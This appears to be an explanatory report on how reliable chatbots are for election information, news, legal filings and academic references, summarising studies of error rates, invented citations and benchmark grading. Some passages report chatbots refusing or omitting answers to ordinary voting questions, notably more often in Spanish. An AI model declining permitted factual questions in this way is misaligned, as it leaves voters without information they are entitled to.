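Voting rules are a demanding test of search because the official answers, though available online, vary by state and change between elections. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a non-profit research group, tested six models on them in June 2026. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes 15 practical questions for each of ten US states, on matters such as registration and postal voting. The researchers turned search on and asked every question once in English and once in Spanish.

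The researchers wrote full answers from official sources before grading the replies. In English, 71% of the replies were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, 6% were outdated and 6% were otherwise inaccurate. GPT-5.5 did best with 89% accurate and complete, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 84%. Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark were all between 61% and 66%.

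GPT-5.5 did well here even though it had guessed freely on AA-Omniscience. The questions in the two tests are very different, but a model that guesses from memory can evidently still do well when it has good pages to read.

de la Fuente and colleagues regard the 12% of replies that were outdated or inaccurate as potentially misleading. Their own grading rules suggest a higher figure. They called a reply incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. By that standard, an incomplete reply can do as much harm as a false one.

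About 20% of DeepSeek's English replies relied on information about past elections, including dates from 2024. The replies alone don't show whether the old dates came from its parameters or from old web pages. Muse Spark twice gave election day as 4 November 2026 instead of 3 November, although the correct date was easy to find.

The team found no clear relationship between what a model cited and whether its answer was right. GPT-5.5 and Gemini did about equally well despite citing very different numbers and kinds of sources.

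The results look somewhat worse than they would for the whole country because the researchers chose ten states with changing rules or past controversies. They also asked each question only once per language, and a chatbot can answer differently the next time. The ranking of the four weaker models therefore means little, but the gap of nearly 20 points between them and Gemini is harder to attribute to chance.

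### News answers and their sources

The largest study of news answers gave more weight to citations. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC in 2025. According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 replies in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

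In EBU (2025), 45% of the replies had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of replies, in which the citation was missing or misleading, or credited the wrong source. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%. The 45% is therefore not a rate of false answers, since a true reply could be counted if its link led to a page that didn't support it.

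One product also had a large effect on the total. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its replies, mostly because of sourcing. If each assistant gave the same number of replies, the other three must have averaged about

$$\frac{4 \times 45\% - 76\%}{3} \approx 35\%$$

The study is more than a year old, and all four products have changed since, but a newer test also found high error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. 90% failed a stricter standard, but that standard also covered bias and the choice of sources, so the higher figure overstates how often the chatbots got facts wrong.

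For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks to see how the answers changed. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked repeated replies to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

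Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as current, and several described a rule for one part of the UK as if it applied across the whole country. The second error drops a qualification, as faulty summaries do, so an accurate page about England can lead to a wrong answer for someone in Scotland.

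The repeated questions also show a weakness in tests that ask each question only once. A chatbot whose answers are right on some days and wrong on others could pass or fail depending on when it is tested. Retrieval adds to this variation because the search results can change as well as the model's wording.

### Inventing an error or copying one

A wrong answer with search on may be a hallucination or a faithful report of an inaccurate web page. Kevin Schaul and Ian Duncan of *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Their analysis of more than 3,000 of the guides, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (2026), found apparent examples of both kinds of error.

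ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia. It cited a small website, much of it written by AI, that contained the same mistake. ChatGPT repeated the page accurately, so the error was in choosing the source. The site's owner has since corrected the mistake.

Claude made a different kind of error for an address in Wyoming. Its answer presented a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova as confirmed. Both were real candidates, but Meier was running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. Claude may have found their names on an accurate page and attached them to the wrong office.

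Google's AI Mode placed an address in Maryland in the wrong district and said Steny Hoyer was facing a Republican challenger there, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January. That answer would have been reasonable a year earlier, so it seems to come from old information, either in the model's parameters or on an old page.

ChatGPT also listed a Senate race in Missouri, which had none in 2026. It seems to have invented the race, but it may have taken it from another faulty website. Schaul and Duncan traced only some of the errors to their sources.

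A user who opened the link would catch Claude's mistake about Wyoming if the page listed the candidates under their real offices, but wouldn't catch ChatGPT's mistake about Burke County, because the page had the same error. To catch a copied error, the user needs a second source that doesn't depend on the first, such as the state's own election website. States United, a US group that works on elections, has criticised chatbots for often relying on crowdsourced websites and failing to direct voters to official ones.

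Retrieval can spread invented facts as well as prevent them. If a website publishes a false statement written by one chatbot, another chatbot may find the page and cite it. The second chatbot's answer is faithful to its source, and the citation makes it look better supported than the original statement.

Declining to answer affected these results too. The guides failed to name a congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of those that did name one got it wrong, which is about 11% of all the guides. ChatGPT, AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest errors, but only because they usually left the district out, which is safer than guessing but makes for a poor voter guide.

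Chatbots seem to handle old falsehoods better than new ones. In its test, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue also asked leading questions based on familiar false claims, such as that voting machines are easy to tamper with. No model endorsed the claims more than 4% of the time. But Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about fake images and false claims then circulating online, even after it had published articles about them.

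A likely reason is that the web contains many rebuttals of an old claim about voting machines and few of a claim that appeared last week. Even after someone publishes a correction, a chatbot has to find it and give it more weight than the pages repeating the claim. Chatbots tested by the company NewsGuard repeated false claims in reply to 35% of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026). Part of that rise may come from chatbots answering questions they used to decline, which would lead them to repeat more falsehoods even if they had become no worse at judging sources.

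### The app and the developer interface

The same model can give different answers in different products. A consumer app adds standing instructions, filters and sometimes special data sources. Companies also sell access through a developer interface, which lets other software send prompts directly to the model and may omit these additions. Researchers often use this interface because they can send thousands of questions automatically.

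This difference led to a dispute about one of the largest tests of election answers. Innovating for the Public Good, a US non-profit, commissioned a study of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini. The questions used the wording of popular Google searches, and the study had collected 151,872 answers by late October. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that, in a sample of October's answers about how to vote, 13.9% were outdated or got a stated fact wrong, and 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

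A third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The non-profit replied that it had got similar results on the web interface. NPR reported both responses in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), along with Microsoft's claim that it had improved Copilot's election answers.

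Anthropic's objection is plausible in principle. It works with Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects official election data, to bring state voting information into conversations on Claude's own website. Software that sends questions to the developer interface might not get that information. Democracy Works' *Powering the Election Information Infrastructure AI Depends On* describes some chatbots that answer directly from the non-profit's data, some that send the voter to a trusted website, and others that give the dates and link to a website for the next steps. Two products built on the same model could therefore answer the same question from different sources.

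But the non-profit's reply answers the objection if the comparison was fair. Nobody can say how much of Claude's one-in-three rate came from missing safeguards without the error rate for each interface, measured on the same questions in the same week.

Companies have raised this objection before. When researchers tested chatbots on voting questions in 2024, a Meta spokesman called the findings "meaningless" because the test didn't match what people normally experience (Fortune, 2024). The Institute for Strategic Dialogue acknowledges the same limit in its own test. It tested five models through the developer interface and Meta's through the ordinary app, so it warns against comparing Meta's results directly with the others.

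Product settings also affect people who don't ask in English. In Gardner's figures, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 55% of Spanish replies were accurate and complete, compared with 71% of English ones. Part of the problem may be a shortage of official pages in Spanish, which a better model wouldn't fix by itself.

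A company can change a product's behaviour quickly without retraining the model. OpenAI and Amazon appeared to alter how their chatbots handled requests for voter guides after *The Washington Post* contacted them, and Amazon paused the feature in Alexa. A published error rate may therefore be out of date within days. It may also be too low for a business that builds its own assistant on a developer interface, because the business can't assume that it gets the app's trusted sources and safeguards. It has to choose the documents, write the instructions and test the answers itself.

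## How reliable are chatbots in professional writing?

At work, people use ChatGPT for writing more than for anything else, and they often start from existing text. In 2025, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, economists from OpenAI and Harvard, published a study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations through the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to a passage quoted in National Review, writing accounted for an average of 40% of work messages in June 2025. In about two-thirds of writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, critique, translate or otherwise change their own text rather than write something new.

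The two-thirds figure covers personal messages as well as work ones. If it also holds for work messages alone, about 27% of them ask the chatbot to change supplied text and about 13% ask for new writing. These categories don't show where the facts came from. A user who requests a new email may supply every fact it needs, while a model asked to strengthen a report may add facts of its own.

In newer data from *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), writing was also the largest category of work conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with shares ranging from 28% to 42%.

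However, requests that depend on facts are growing. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary of the 2025 study, reports that information-seeking rose from 14% to 24% of all messages, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* lists content creation, health-related documentation and information retrieval among the fastest-growing tasks at work. OpenAI says its figures cover only individual accounts, so they probably under-represent business use.

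### The same chatbot in two offices

The mix of tasks can make the same model seem reliable in one office and unreliable in another. Suppose that two offices each produce 100 documents with it. Office A mostly has it edit drafts that staff have written. Office B mostly asks for new reports and leaves the model to supply the facts from memory. Suppose also that the model introduces an average of 0.1 factual errors per edit and 1 per new report. With $n_e$ edits and $n_d$ new reports, the expected number of errors is

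$$E = 0.1\,n_e + 1\,n_d$$

| | Edits | New reports | Errors from edits | Errors from new reports | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 90 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 19 |
| Office B | 20 | 80 | 2 | 80 | 82 |

These numbers are all invented, but they show how much the mix of tasks can matter. Office B gets more than four times as many errors as Office A from the same model. Even in Office A, the ten new reports produce slightly more errors than the ninety edits.

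A model that edited twice as accurately would reduce Office B's errors by only one. Pasting the facts into the prompt could help much more. If that cut errors in new reports from 1 to 0.3 per report, Office B's total would fall from 82 to 26.

Checking can widen the relative gap between the offices. If staff catch 80% of the errors in edits but only 40% of those in new reports, about 8 errors remain in Office A's documents and 48 in Office B's, so Office B now has six times as many. The example treats every edit as equally risky, which understates Office A's errors if its staff send the same file back many times, as happened in the DELEGATE-52 test.

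### What an author can compare

Staff would probably catch a larger share of the errors in edits than in answers, because they have the original text and usually know what they meant. If a model changes 12% to 21%, software that compares the two versions will mark the change. An invented reference has no earlier version to compare it with. Staff have to look for the source, and failing to find it doesn't prove it is fake, since a search can miss a real but obscure work.

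Asking a chatbot to confirm its own citations is no substitute for checking them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case about an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers stood by them and submitted what appeared to be copies of the decisions. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that ChatGPT had generated those too. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

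### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a database in 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were a real problem for courts. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026.

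Most of the cases involve people representing themselves. In the United States, lawyers account for 587 of 1,492 entries, according to an October count by Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data. Entries involving US lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had already reached 361 for 2026. Few entries include the name of the AI tool, but some of the tools named are research products sold to lawyers, so the output of specialised tools still needs checking.

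These counts don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, and the database leaves out every false citation that no court noticed. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't many cases, "all things considered". That is plausible given how many documents courts receive, but the database isn't enough to confirm it.

The recent fall in cases is also hard to interpret. The database has 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 it lists for the fourth quarter, so some additions were apparently older decisions. Courts also take time to rule, so a September decision may concern a brief from the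 spring.

Even if chatbots invented fewer cases, their legal writing might still be unreliable. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a model may cite a real case for a point the case doesn't make, or rely on a decision that another court has since set aside. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client didn't need to give up. Someone has to read a case to tell whether it supports the argument, even after a lookup tool has shown that the case exists.

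### Invented references in academic writing

Errors in academic references are easier to measure because researchers can ask models for references and check every one. In June 2025, Jake Linardon had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders, each with at least 20 references. Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were to works that don't exist, and another 64 were to real works but contained errors, such as the wrong year (Linardon, 2025, *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*). In total, 99 references (56%) were faulty, although the paper's abstract describes the share as nearly two-thirds.

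GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, compared with 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, two conditions that researchers have studied less. This fits the wider finding that models do worse on rare facts. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from only six reviews.

A working link didn't show that a reference was real. GPT-4o gave a DOI, a permanent code that leads to a publication, for 33 of the invented references. In 21 cases the code led to a real article on something else.

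Newer models still invent references when they can't search. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. Of 24,518 replies, 55.4% named a paper that the team couldn't find in any of four indexes. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

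The passages may have made these rates unusually high. In 50 of the 69, the reference the researchers removed was itself a fabrication that had appeared in print. A real paper that fits such a passage may be hard to find or may not exist.

Models also made mistakes about real papers. When a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the journal and year were right more than 95% of the time, but the list of authors was right only 52% of the time. Typically the first author was correct and the model had invented the others. A quick search for the title would not catch this, because it would find the paper.

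A low fabrication rate can also mislead a writer, because a chatbot can lower its rate by declining to answer. In the team's results, Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, inventing a paper in 10.2% of replies, but it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time. When it did give one, the paper was invented 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented a paper in only 13.0% of its replies, so its references were less likely to be fake. However, it gave the correct authors for only 28.7% of the real papers it named.

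### How many invented references reach print

Invented references make up a much smaller share of those in finished papers, presumably because authors find most references themselves and check some of the others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched several large databases for 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real references never match a database entry, often because of formatting problems or obscure sources. The researchers therefore used the share of unmatched references before chatbots became common as a baseline, and estimated hallucinations from the rise above it.

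By August 2025, an estimated 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, a collection of published biomedical papers, were hallucinated. The estimate was 1.91% for SSRN, which hosts early versions of papers in fields such as social science and law. Peer review removed few hallucinated references. In papers traced from the biology site bioRxiv to their published versions, 85.3% of them remained.

Another audit of PubMed Central, *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), reports a far lower figure of 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, or about one in 24,000. The share of papers containing at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

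Zhao and colleagues' rate of invented references for PubMed Central is more than 60 times the second audit's, partly because the second audit averages over three years in which the problem grew quickly. But its figures imply that even at the end of 2025 only about 0.013% of references were invented, roughly a twentieth of Zhao and colleagues' estimate.

The method probably explains much of the remaining gap. The second audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier, so it would have missed any invented reference without one. The researchers estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were truly fabricated, but they didn't estimate how many they had missed, so their total is best read as a minimum. The total also can't show that chatbots caused every case. According to Practical Neurology, the researchers list paper mills (businesses that sell fake research) and deliberate misconduct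 as other possible causes.

These figures measure a different risk from the tests of models. The 35% figure applies to a writer who asks a chatbot without search for a reference, while a reader who picks a reference at random from a published biomedical paper faces a risk well below 1%.

### How grading changes the result

A legal memo can meet nearly every requirement and still misstate a contract, and whether it passes a test depends on the grading. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, built a set of tasks in which a model receives a client's documents and must produce finished legal work. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes a task about the $458 million purchase of a fictional software company. The model must review eight important contracts and other papers, then write a memo for the deal team and the board. The task counts as complete only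 if the memo meets all 57 pass-or-fail criteria.

Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 such tasks and adds a penalty for hallucinations. Three language models judge each memo or other document against the criteria and check it against the supplied files. If they find a hallucination that would mislead a reader on a substantive point, the task scores zero even if the work meets every criterion. The table shows five of the leading results from December 2026.

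| Model | Criteria met | Material hallucinations per task | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 95.5% | 0.62 | 13.1% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0% | 0.75 | 7.2% |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the criteria than any other model among the top 15 results, but it came tenth on the final score. If its 1.68 material hallucinations per task were spread at random, only about

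$$e^{-1.68} \approx 19\%$$

of its tasks would be free of them. Its score could then be no higher than 19%, however good the rest of the work was. Someone choosing a model by the share of criteria met would have picked one that typically misled the reader more than once per task.

The scores at the top of the table are low mainly because a task must meet every criterion to count, not because the models invented facts. A model that passed 94.4% of criteria would complete a 57-criterion task only about 4% of the time if its failures were independent. Astra for Law scored 20.8%, but it averaged 0.03 hallucinations per task, so at most about 3% of its tasks can have contained one.

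The results also show that supplying documents does not eliminate hallucinations. The models had the client's files in every task, yet three of the five in the table averaged more than one material hallucination for every two tasks. The judges were also language models, and one came from OpenAI, which made the top two models. Artificial Analysis reports that the judges showed little bias towards their own companies' models.

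Other tests measure which document people prefer. In Harvey's BigLaw Bench: Arena, lawyers see two outputs for the same task and choose one (de la Roche, 2025, *Introducing BigLaw Bench*). Artificial Analysis runs one test that ranks models by blind comparisons of work from 44 occupations, and another that measures how models communicate, not whether they are correct.

With this kind of grading, readers weigh an invented contract term against clear structure and good prose, so a polished memo could win despite the error, especially if the reader doesn't check the contract. The two approaches may agree more often when the readers are experts. Harvey's studies found that hallucinations were a major factor in which outputs lawyers preferred, which is why Artificial Analysis added the rule. The published results don't include lawyers' preferences for the same 120 tasks, so they can't show how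 far the rankings would differ.

### Which working practices have evidence behind them?

Supplying the chatbot with the facts has the strongest evidence behind it, including the large gains in the test on Mexican financial regulation. That test involved short answers, though, and the Harvey results show that errors can still get into a long document. For references, it makes sense to paste in the full record, including all the authors, because models often fill in missing authors incorrectly.

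Writers can also avoid asking a chatbot for references they haven't supplied. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found no formal citations in 3,030 replies from ten models when the prompt didn't request any, though this may not hold for every model or subject. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) found that newer open models cited far more sources than older ones in work on research-level mathematics, and so gave more fake references per reply. The researchers suggest that developers trained these models to cite sources found by searching, and that the models kept citing without internet access.

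Writers can ask the model to mark gaps, for example by writing "[date needed]" instead of guessing. This is sensible, but the evidence that it works is only indirect. The models in Belem and colleagues' study often failed to follow a similar instruction, so this one will probably prevent some invented facts but not all. The marked gaps also give the writer a list of facts to look up.

The safest way to limit an edit is to paste in only the passage that needs work, because the model can't alter text it doesn't receive. However, it may choose a term that conflicts with the rest of the document. Telling a model to make minimal changes to a whole text is less reliable. In a study by Abdulhai and colleagues, models given that instruction still made large changes to students' essays.

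Writing software can help writers check a model's changes by keeping each one separate. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) describes InkSync, an editor in which the model suggests individual edits to a document. In an ordinary chat, the model returns a whole revised text, and the writer has to find the differences. Software that compares versions finds them exactly, but it helps most after light edits. After a full paraphrase, it marks nearly every sentence, and the writer has to read both texts to compare their meanings.

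Names, numbers and quotations deserve a separate check, because a small error in them can change a fact while the sentence still reads well. A writer can search the source for the exact words of a quotation. Even people who know the subject well have published such errors. According to Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026), *The New York Times* found invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality.

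Researchers have tested filtering out invented references by asking several models for citations and keeping only those that match. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same citation. The method discards real works that only one model gives, so it may favour well-known papers. It also can't show that a paper supports the writer's claim. For a short list, a library database is a better check because it can also confirm the authors and year.

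People check chatbot output less than they say they do. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, but 42% copied reference entries without checking them. Checking can use up the time the chatbot saved. Axios describes a study of service workers in which the main reason for not checking AI-generated content was that nobody paid attention to the errors. If the same is true in other offices, having a colleague look up a few citations from each document may work better than reminding people to be careful.
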